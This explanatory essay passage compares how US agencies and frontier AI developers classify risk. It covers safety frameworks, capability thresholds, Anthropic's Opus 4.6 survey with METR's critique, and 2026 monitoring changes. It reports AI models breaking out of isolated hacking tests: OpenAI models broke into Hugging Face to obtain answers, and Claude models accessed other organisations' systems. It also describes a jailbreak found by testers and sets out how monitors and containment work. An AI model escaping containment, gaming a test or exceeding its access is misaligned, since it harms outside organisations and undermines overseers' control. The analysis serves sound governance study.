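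For the first version, the department needs evidence of how the rank affects its officers' decisions. It could take some closed claims, show each one to several officers with a high or low rank chosen at random, and see whether the decisions change. If officers refuse 12% of the claims whichever rank they see, the rank is hardly a basis for their decisions. If they refuse 30% of claims with a high-risk rank and 10% of the same claims with a low-risk one, the rank has a large influence. The memo doesn't define when a large influence becomes a principal basis, but a department with the second result would struggle to defend leaving the label off.

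The European test is quicker to apply here because it doesn't depend on how the officers behave. The software evaluates individuals' eligibility from their personal data, which is enough to require the heavy review. This leads to some over-scrutiny, since a ranking that officers ignore would carry the same obligations as one they follow blindly. That seems reasonable for a system that could wrongly stop someone's rent money.

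The obligations that follow from Europe's stricter classification may not apply until August 2030 if the department installs the system before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design. An American agency that labels the same system high-risk today must already have the safeguards in place or turn it off.

### What the figures can't settle

The American figures are good evidence that agencies apply the label inconsistently, but weaker evidence that they apply it too rarely. The tiny number at HHS, the downgraded threat-sorting tools and the labels that disappeared near the deadline all suggest under-labelling, which agencies also have an incentive to do. But each has an innocent explanation that nobody can rule out from a few lines in a spreadsheet.

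The 110 "presumed but not" uses are the easiest place to start because the agencies have already written down their reasons. If all 110 had kept the label, the high-impact share would have been 15.4%, close to the 2024 level. OMB can request all of these written reasons, and it could also require agencies to publish them in full. The memo now calls only for summaries.

The larger unknown is how many of the 3,166 uses that agencies did not label high-impact should have been. Suppose an outside auditor examined a random 300 of them and found nine that deserved the label. At that 3% rate, agencies would have missed about 95 uses in the whole group, and the 445 they did label would be 82% of the 540 that qualified. If the auditor found 30, the estimate would rise to about 317 missed uses, and the share caught would fall to 58%. The auditor would also need to check some of the 445, since these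 estimates assume that all of them were labeled correctly.

Such an audit would have to go beyond the inventory's descriptions by examining logs, talking to staff, and comparing decisions with the software's output. Inspectors general, who investigate federal agencies from within but independently of their managers, have the access to do this. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the Small Business Administration's inspector general called on the agency to classify its high-impact uses better. This case can't be generalized to the whole government, because the SBA is one small agency and an agency that attracts an audit may be worse than average.

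An audit of the list would miss systems that aren't on it. GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 early agency inventories it checked. Reporting has since improved, but Brookings notes that some offices are still unsure what to report and that the 2025 inventory omits the AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. Auditors could find some of these missing uses in purchase records and network logs, as they could in New South Wales.

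## How do AI developers decide how dangerous a model is?

A government agency usually classifies one use of AI at a time, but an AI developer has to classify a whole model, which one customer might use to write a staff newsletter and another to search for security flaws. The developer often can't know who its customers will be, so it looks at what the model could do if someone misused it or if it acted without permission. Its safety framework sets out how dangerous a model's abilities can be before the model needs extra protection.

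### Dangers, thresholds and tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. It tracks an ability only if tests can measure it and it could plausibly cause a new kind of severe harm that is immediate or impossible to undo. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

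Deciding which abilities to list is a form of triage. Some abilities that don't meet all the criteria, such as helping to build a nuclear weapon, go on a separate research list that has no High or Critical thresholds. A danger can therefore go without the closest scrutiny because nobody yet knows how to measure it.

Each tracked ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. In biology, a High model could help someone with basic training make a known threat, while a Critical one could help an expert create a dangerous new one.

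A model rated High needs safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, because a model that can break into well-defended systems might be able to escape its developer's systems.

Developers can't test directly whether a model would help a terrorist, so they use substitute tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 describes a trial in which experts tried to write a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Experts who had the model's help made an average of 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18. The warning line was an average under 1.8, so Anthropic took this as evidence that the model was below the company's next biological threshold.

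Anthropic had previously set that threshold at 4.5 errors and lowered it after consulting experts. The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, but a future model whose users averaged three errors would have set off the alarm under the old threshold and won't under the new one. The new threshold may be more realistic, but Anthropic chose both thresholds for testing its own models.

Tests can also underestimate a model, because better tools may bring out abilities that the testers missed. On one programming task, Opus 4.6 made code run 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard setup and 427 times faster with an experimental one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU law, treats the results of a single round of testing as the minimum a model can do.

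### Who recommends and who decides

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It then advises OpenAI's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The leadership can reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

Three specialist teams at Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 and wrote a report, which a fourth team criticised. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the safety framework, made the decision.

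Both companies separate testing from deciding, but the people who decide work for the company. Boeing's employees were in a similar position when they rated MCAS, though a regulator had delegated that authority to them and could take it back. Outsiders may not know who does the testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

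### Three companies' levels

Anthropic used to sort models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Most of its models needed the ordinary ASL-2 protections, and ASL-3 added stronger security and filters against weapons-related requests. Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra protection. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the third version of Google DeepMind's framework, which added a level for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. The company also sets lower "alert thresholds", meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level.

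| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Levels** | High and Critical | Four thresholds; "ASL-3" survives as the name of a set of protections | Critical Capability Levels for each danger |
| **Dangers** | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical and biological weapons (two thresholds), sabotage by AI, automated research | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, AI that evades control |
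| **Effect of reaching a level** | Safeguards before release, or during development if Critical | Planned protections and a published account of the risk | A documented safety argument before release |
| **Who decides** | Company leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance bodies |

Two companies can therefore treat the same model differently. Opus 4.6 did so well on Anthropic's cybersecurity tests that the tests could no longer measure progress. Anthropic had no cybersecurity threshold for the model to cross, but it strengthened its safeguards against misuse anyway. At OpenAI, results like those would at least have raised the question of which level applied.

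OpenAI also uses two definitions of harm. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. An attack that killed 200 people would meet that definition but fall well short of "severe" harm in the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising its rules, but OpenAI still used the 2025 definitions in September. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of each major training run before continuing it.

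### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could release a model with ASL-2 protections if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds. Otherwise the model needed ASL-3 protections. Anthropic replaced this system on 24 February 2026. The current version of the policy, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026.

The biggest change is that Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other companies don't. It argues that if one careful company paused while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace.

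Anthropic also stopped tying its recommendations to ASLs, because it could not say in advance which tests or protections future models would need. It now recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It publishes a Risk Report on its own models every three to six months.

Anthropic has greatly raised its threshold for automated AI research. The old threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a likely cause. In Anthropic's example, a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind AI by 9, so a year at double speed would multiply it by 81.

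A model could reach the old threshold long before the new one. Anthropic partly makes up for this with a separate threshold for sabotage, which applies once a widely trusted AI system could plausibly do lasting damage.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research centre, welcomes the extra transparency but notes that this still depends largely on self-reporting. It would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make commitments it won't keep. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on for important decisions. These views are compatible, because a company can be right to drop a promise it should never have made.

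The revision makes it harder for outsiders to catch a misclassification. Under the old policy, they could ask whether a model had crossed a stated threshold and whether the matching protections were in place. Now they have to judge an argument, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good one. The revised policy guarantees an outside review only if a model crosses the new research threshold and the published report omits important information, or if the trust that oversees Anthropic asks for one.

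### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, allows a lighter process for models that resemble an earlier one. A developer that has signed the Code can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for a particular risk. The developer might use the lighter process for biological weapons and still have to do a full assessment for cyberattacks.

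The reference model must have completed the Code's full assessment or gone on the market before the Code came out. The developer must know that model well and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must not create materially different ways for harm to happen, and its scores on a set of quick tests must be no higher than the reference model's, except for negligible or harmless increases. The developer must know of no other difference that would raise the risk. If the new model qualifies, the developer doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk.

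This saves effort on minor updates, but small changes could add up over a long chain of models, as they did with 510(k) devices. To guard against such a chain, the Code requires newer reference models to have had a full assessment, but older models can serve as references without having gone through the Code's process.

A different weakness of the quick tests is that if the reference model already scores 100%, no later model can score higher, however much more dangerous it is. The developer would then have to detect the difference some other way, even though missing it would save the developer time and money.

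### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is unclear, a model's classification depends on the burden of proof. A developer can require its staff to rule out that the model has reached a threshold, or wait for proof that the model has.

Suppose one in ten new models is over a danger threshold. Every model over the threshold passes a certain test, and so do half of the models below it. A model that fails must then be below the threshold, but a model that passes has an 18% chance of being over it. A developer that needs the chance to be below 5% will treat a model that passes as dangerous, while a developer that acts only when the chance is above 50% will treat the same model as harmless.

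As models improve, more of the harmless ones pass too. Once they all pass, the test is "saturated": a pass no longer changes the chance that a model is dangerous, which stays at 10%. The first developer must then treat every new model as dangerous unless it finds other evidence, and the second will treat every new model as harmless.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise says that some of its tests can help show that a model hasn't reached a threshold, but that passing them doesn't establish that it has.

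Requiring developers to rule thresholds out can produce many false alarms. In the saturated example, nine out of ten models in the heavy category wouldn't belong there. That many false alarms would overwhelm an office with 200 proposals, but a developer releases far fewer frontier models, so it can handle them more easily. Its users may still face delays and refusals.

### Classifying upwards under doubt

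In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections without having determined that the model needed them. Anthropic said it had clearly ruled out that earlier models would help people with basic training make weapons, but could not do so for Opus 4. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer, as having High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

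It is hard to know whether those decisions were right. If nobody uses a protected model to make a weapon, the protections may have worked, or the model may never have been capable enough to help.

OpenAI had treated some models as High in cybersecurity since GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, but none as Critical. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for its model Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results.

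OpenAI isolated Astra's testing environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored its reasoning for risky behaviour. It also paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet the stricter rules. These steps were less drastic than a halt to development, which the *Preparedness Framework* prescribes for a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

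On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known software flaws. Because it might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had known about. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

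If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have had no formal reason to apply the stricter rules during those 25 days. The early decision still had drawbacks. Constantin reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing needs. OpenAI also warned that its safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including efforts to defend computer systems.

Three decisions to place a model in the higher category don't show that developers usually err on the side of caution, because a company looks responsible when it announces such a decision. It has less reason to publicise leaving a model in the lower category when the risk was uncertain, although Anthropic did publish a good deal about its decision to do so with Opus 4.6.

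### Sixteen employees and Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, shortly before replacing its old policy. The hard question was whether the model had reached AI R&D-4, the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher.

Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests no longer provided useful evidence, and it relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The model scored 0.61 on a set of research tasks, and only a score below 0.60 would have shown that it was under the threshold. It also achieved a 427-fold speed-up, above the level that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of expert work. But it fell short on some tasks. For example, a program it wrote for an unfamiliar language passed only 66% of the harder checks, below the target of 90%.

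The survey asked whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools.

| First answer | Staff |
|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months | 11 |
| Likely within three months | 3 |
| Already possible | 2 |

Anthropic then contacted the five people in the last two rows. It said that several had given other answers that didn't fit, such as saying that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with help. According to Anthropic, all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

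Anthropic hadn't decided beforehand how many positive answers would count against the model. It expected "many" for a model over the threshold, but it is unclear whether five out of 16 qualifies. It also surveyed a broader group than in earlier surveys, which had concentrated on heavy users. That made the sample more representative but probably included people who knew less about what the model could do.

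Anthropic had other evidence that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold. Its staff found a significant number of real research tasks that the model failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. Even so, the company called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model".

### What METR found wrong

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined the survey when Anthropic used it again in its February 2026 Risk Report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the evidence was not enough to show that the risk was very low.

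The lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who saw a 1% chance would have ticked the same box as someone who saw a 45% chance. All 16 people could have ticked it even if they put the chance at 40% on average, which is far from ruling the threshold out. METR suggests adding an option for under 1% or letting people write in a percentage.

The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Its title mentioned ASL-4, the level in question, and the key question appeared under a label about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR considers both this and the small sample minor problems.

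METR also doubts that people can judge how much AI affects their work. In its 2025 experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, the survey would have exaggerated the model's abilities, so this weakness doesn't necessarily mean the model was more dangerous than it looked.

The reported result was also wrong, because one of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly said that the chance was below 50%. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) says that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic should have reported that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one didn't answer.

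METR's broadest objection is that even a perfect survey showing that AI can't fully replace researchers wouldn't rule out the danger of AI greatly speeding up research. For example, AI could run and analyse every experiment while people chose the direction.

### How one-sided follow-up shifts the answer

Checking surprising answers is sensible, but checking only those that point one way can bias the result even if every correction is right.

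In a different, hypothetical survey of 16 people, six really think a model has reached a threshold and ten don't. Each has a one-in-five chance of misreading the question and giving the opposite answer. The organisers then talk to some of them and correct any misreadings they find.

| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Real opinions | 6 | 10 |
| First answers, on average | 6.8 | 9.2 |
| After checking only the "yes" answers | 4.8 | 11.2 |
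| After checking every answer | 6 | 10 |

Checking only the "yes" answers makes the count less accurate than checking none. It removes two mistaken "yes" answers that had offset the 1.2 mistaken "no" answers, which remain.

This effect can't by itself explain how five positive answers at Anthropic became none, because people who meant "yes" would have stood by it. Either none of the five meant it, or the conversations changed some minds. Employees may find it harder to give an inconvenient answer to a colleague than on a form. METR saw no sign of strong pressure and rates the follow-up as a minor issue, but it received only summaries of the conversations.

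If five of the 16 people misunderstood the question or changed their minds when they thought again, as Anthropic says, some of the other 11 who answered "unlikely" may have done the same. For example, one of them might have imagined replacing a senior researcher, which is a harder threshold. Estimates of how much the model raised people's productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, and it would have been worth also messaging anyone near the top of that range who answered "unlikely".

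Anthropic's survey included only 16 people, so Anthropic could have contacted all of them. In a larger survey, a developer could recheck a random sample from each side, using an interviewer who doesn't know the first answers. The developer should also publish the counts from before and after, as Anthropic did in its system card.

### Low risk, weak evidence

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone.

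Those months of public use came after the release, so they couldn't have informed Anthropic's decision. METR published its review in May, three months after customers got the model. The review was also less independent because Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto or remove anything, and METR wants to limit such veto rights in future.

The classification mattered less than it might have, because Anthropic took most of the precautions anyway. AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case that the company had addressed the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic wrote a sabotage risk report to meet the second requirement, and METR (2026) reviewed it separately and found its evidence generally clear. A developer can easily take the next level's precautions when they require little more than a document. The choice would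 have been much harder if the next level had required months of new security work before release.

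## Have developers given too little scrutiny to dangerous models or activities?

Anthropic lost little by being cautious over Opus 4.6. In three other episodes from 2026, outsiders questioned, for different reasons, whether OpenAI or Anthropic had been careful enough. A developer can give too little scrutiny in three ways, and so can a benefits office.

| Error | In a benefits office | At an AI developer |
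|---|---|---|
| Rating the model too low | Staff class a benefit-scoring system as a drafting aid | Staff place a model below a capability threshold it has reached |
| Rating the activity too low | Staff supervise the live system but let engineers test it on real claims unwatched | Staff monitor everyday use but not a risky test |
| Attaching too little to a correct rating | A high-risk system needs only one extra signature | A model reaches a threshold, but some important safeguards don't apply |

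Fixing one of these errors can leave the others in place. For example, a better test of a model's abilities won't help if the developer already knows the model is dangerous but runs it without monitoring it.

### A High rating without all the safeguards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains why this coding model, released in February 2026, was the first the company treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. The model passed OpenAI's warning thresholds on three kinds of hacking test. For instance, it solved 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, while its predecessor solved eight. OpenAI considers such results necessary but not sufficient for High capability. In one set of multi-stage scenarios from Irregular, a security company, the model solved none. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had High capability, but treated it as High because it couldn't rule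 that out.

Because of the rating, OpenAI added safeguards against misuse by customers. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, ran automated checks on conversations and required some users to verify their identity. Testers from the UK AI Security Institute still found, in about ten hours, a general way to get forbidden answers with a single message, though it sometimes took many tries.

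Critics focused on different safeguards, those against misalignment. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, perhaps by deceiving people or sabotaging research. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought OpenAI's framework required such safeguards for any model rated High in cybersecurity. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before release.

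OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when High cybersecurity capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown that ability. It also called its own wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions.

OpenAI's reading makes some practical sense, since a model that can hack but soon loses track of its work is less likely to carry out a long plan of its own. But OpenAI used opposite burdens of proof for the two abilities, treating High hacking ability as present because it couldn't rule it out and long-range autonomy as absent because the model hadn't demonstrated it. OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement.

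Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being truly High in cybersecurity and a 30% chance of having long-range autonomy. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 15%. A cautious developer might consider that enough to justify adding the safeguards.

There was some evidence that the model could work autonomously. OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and testers at a US government centre saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. The government's experts may have guided the model, so this doesn't prove that it could have done the analysis alone. The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

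OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for signs of misalignment for five months, and the results suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low tendency to misbehave. Apollo Research, an outside tester, also found little deception, although the model was much better at sabotage tasks than earlier models. But OpenAI reviewed sessions only afterwards, and it acknowledged that this wasn't enough protection to meet its standard for internal use.

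Under OpenAI's reading, a model rated "High" for hacking ability gets some of the safeguards listed for High models only if it also has a second ability. Many people would assume that it gets all of them. Nobody in this dispute complained that OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability too low, and the rating may even have been too high.

The wording matters legally because of SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026. It requires major AI companies to publish and follow safety frameworks, and prohibits misleading statements about compliance. Violations could lead to millions of dollars in fines. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the relevant documents didn't look ambiguous. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the potential violation especially embarrassing because the law lets companies choose their own safety plans. OpenAI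 said it was confident it had complied.

In February, the California Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. Whatever the outcome, a law that holds companies to their own promises gives them a reason to write vague ones, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise with two plausible meanings.

### A dangerous test outside the main monitoring

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it had never intended to release. It had turned off the safeguards it uses for customers so that it could measure the most the models could do.

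That is a sensible way to run such a test, since testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. But it removes a layer of protection, which makes the remaining layers more important. Yet OpenAI monitored this test less than some of its other work.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had prioritized internal deployments of frontier models and frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It considered these the highest-risk work because they could combine advanced abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. It did not monitor all the other runs in which a model used tools. Constantin reports that monitoring wasn't running on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what that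 model could do.

The test probably looked safer than it was because the models had no direct internet access. But it was low-risk only as long as that isolation held, and OpenAI was testing the models' ability to get past security. The environmental regulators in Black and Baldwin's study had a similar problem with sites that were low-risk only because someone managed them well. For a hacking test, it would be safer to base the level of monitoring on the possibility that the model escapes its isolation.

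OpenAI already had a suitable tool, a monitor for long internal sessions that could pause a model and alert its user. It described the monitor in the same week that it disclosed the break-in. When OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which a model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions and missed only minor ones. OpenAI chose the sessions and judged the results itself, so this is limited evidence that the monitor would have caught the break-in.

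OpenAI intentionally left these safeguards off during the hacking test. A monitor that blocked attacks would have spoiled the measurements, but one that only raised an alarm when a model left the test environment would not necessarily have affected them.

### Did OpenAI underrate the models too?

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity, not Critical. Several experts said the break-in seemed to meet the Critical definition (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*). If they were right, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development. Johnston noted that the models had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown security flaws.

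Johnston also saw room for doubt, because the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the ones in this case were severe enough. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical, but promised to finish investigating and then review the incident under its framework.

In September, OpenAI said Astra was the first model it had designated as Critical, so it evidently hadn't given that label to either of the models involved in the break-in. OpenAI says Astra was not involved.

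The break-in doesn't prove that either model was Critical on its own, because they worked together and OpenAI had not said how much each contributed. It also had only one victim, so it doesn't show that a model could break into many well-defended systems. But a model can also qualify as Critical by devising a new attack on one well-defended target when given a general goal, and the break-in comes closer to that. OpenAI placed Astra under stricter rules because it couldn't rule out the Critical level. By that standard, a successful attack on a real company seems a good reason to have done the same for the prototype. OpenAI deactivated the prototype after the incident, but it had already released GPT-5.6 Sol.

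Johnston also returned to the February dispute. The models had reportedly operated for days without help, so OpenAI could no longer say they lacked long-range autonomy, and Johnston asked where the safeguards against misalignment were. But Nolan describes those safeguards as protection for large-scale internal deployment. If a hacking test doesn't count as deployment, OpenAI could have met the safeguard requirement and still left the test unmonitored.

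Staff who underestimate a model are more likely to consider a test of it routine, so the first error could have contributed to the second. A Critical rating brings safeguards during development, so it might have forced staff to look again. But rating the model correctly would have been enough only if those safeguards also covered evaluations.

### What OpenAI monitors now

Right after the break-in, OpenAI paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. OpenAI says the new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In mid-August, many training and evaluation jobs for Astra were still waiting to meet them. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the front of the queue, so the delays must have affected some of that work too.

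It also monitors more of its work:

| Work | Before the break-in | By 18 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment of frontier models | A main focus of monitoring | Still monitored, with extra rules for Astra |
| Frontier reinforcement learning runs | A main focus of monitoring | Monitoring required if the model uses tools |
| Evaluations with tools | Not all monitored | Monitoring required for models at least as capable as Sol |
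| Any other use of Astra with tools | Not applicable | Monitoring required since 7 August |

The new system starts with detectors that check a model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a small piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert people within 30 minutes of the system finding a concern. If the concern is a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm before they are expected to pause the work. The models in the July incident reportedly worked for days, so an hour's delay would have left plenty of time to intervene if the system had noticed the problem.

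This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use, though the figure varies a lot. That can be a small part of a developer's total. If hacking evaluations used 5% of the computing power a company devotes to running models, monitoring them would add about 1% to that total, while monitoring everything would add 20%. OpenAI hasn't published the real share, but a developer probably has enough computing power to watch a few unusually dangerous activities closely if it identifies them correctly.

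The August rule still depends on an estimate of how capable a model is. It would have covered the July prototype, which OpenAI knew was more capable than Sol. But if OpenAI wrongly judged a future model to be weaker than Sol, tests of that model could go unmonitored.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, groups safeguards by what the company is doing with a model. During research, the company focuses on containing the model. Internal deployment adds alignment tests and close monitoring, and external deployment adds protection against misuse by customers. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the news site 日本時事新聞, reports that training now takes place offline and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also order a research job to stop, which cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds.

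Keeping training offline protects against a mistaken rating because the rule applies before anyone has finished measuring what the model can do. The automatic stop also avoids a wait of up to half an hour for staff to decide whether an alarm is real, at least for alarms about internet access.

### Unwatched work at Anthropic

Like OpenAI, Anthropic gave evaluations too little protection. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four occasions when Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, all during hacking evaluations built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the environment was misconfigured and connected to the internet. As usual in such tests, the models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic gives to released models.

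Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. This search was a kind of triage, and it missed the fourth incident, from January 2026, because staff had wrongly left some transcripts out of that group, including the one that contained it. Anthropic came across that incident only in August, while preparing material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

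If a bad network setting was the only problem, Anthropic needed better checks on its partner's tests, but if the models were also too willing to do harm, it needed to reconsider how far it could trust them elsewhere. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames both the security failure and the models' behavior, citing motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. It had earlier told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, and later walked the letter back, according to a list of criticisms by Calvin that appears in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

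Another gap lasted much longer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months, an average of about 400,000 exchanges a day. Contractors may be less likely than the public to seek help with a weapon, and the figure doesn't show that any of them did. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap, so it hadn't decided that the work was safe enough to go without filters. Rating the models as higher-risk wouldn't have helped, because Anthropic already thought they needed the filters.

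The companies' legal commitments may not cover much of this internal work. OpenAI's compliance document for California and the EU covers models it has deployed externally, but internal ones only "in some cases". Calvin also lists Anthropic's equivalent as having no binding provisions on internal deployments. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends that document as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when methods change this quickly, but it also makes it harder for a regulator to show that a company broke its rules on internal work.

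### A low rating that depends on limited abilities

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment. Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is notes. Soon afterwards, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kinds of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

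In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the low-risk rating as a best guess, but for a different reason. They relied mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on the safeguards and Anthropic's alignment training. They thought the report's case was too weak to rule out misalignment confidently, and they doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

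The reason for a low risk rating affects how long it stays accurate. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being seriously misaligned, a 1% chance of being capable enough to cause a catastrophe in secret, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards if it tries. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1 in 2,000. If a later model has a 50% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 1 in 40. A developer that credited its safeguards for the original low risk might not anticipate the increase. Boeing's rating of MCAS similarly became outdated when the system became more powerful.

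Anthropic starts its argument by claiming that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but it acknowledges as a limitation that they could be stronger than it believes. It also warns that abilities could change suddenly as models grow. In the worst case, where a model is severely misaligned across many situations and nobody knows it, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that something would prevent a catastrophe.

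The review shows that Anthropic's methods might not have revealed the mistake if it had rated its models too low, but not that it did so. Jurkovic and colleagues call the review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic again had a veto and didn't use it, and METR says that it changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic was checking the text.

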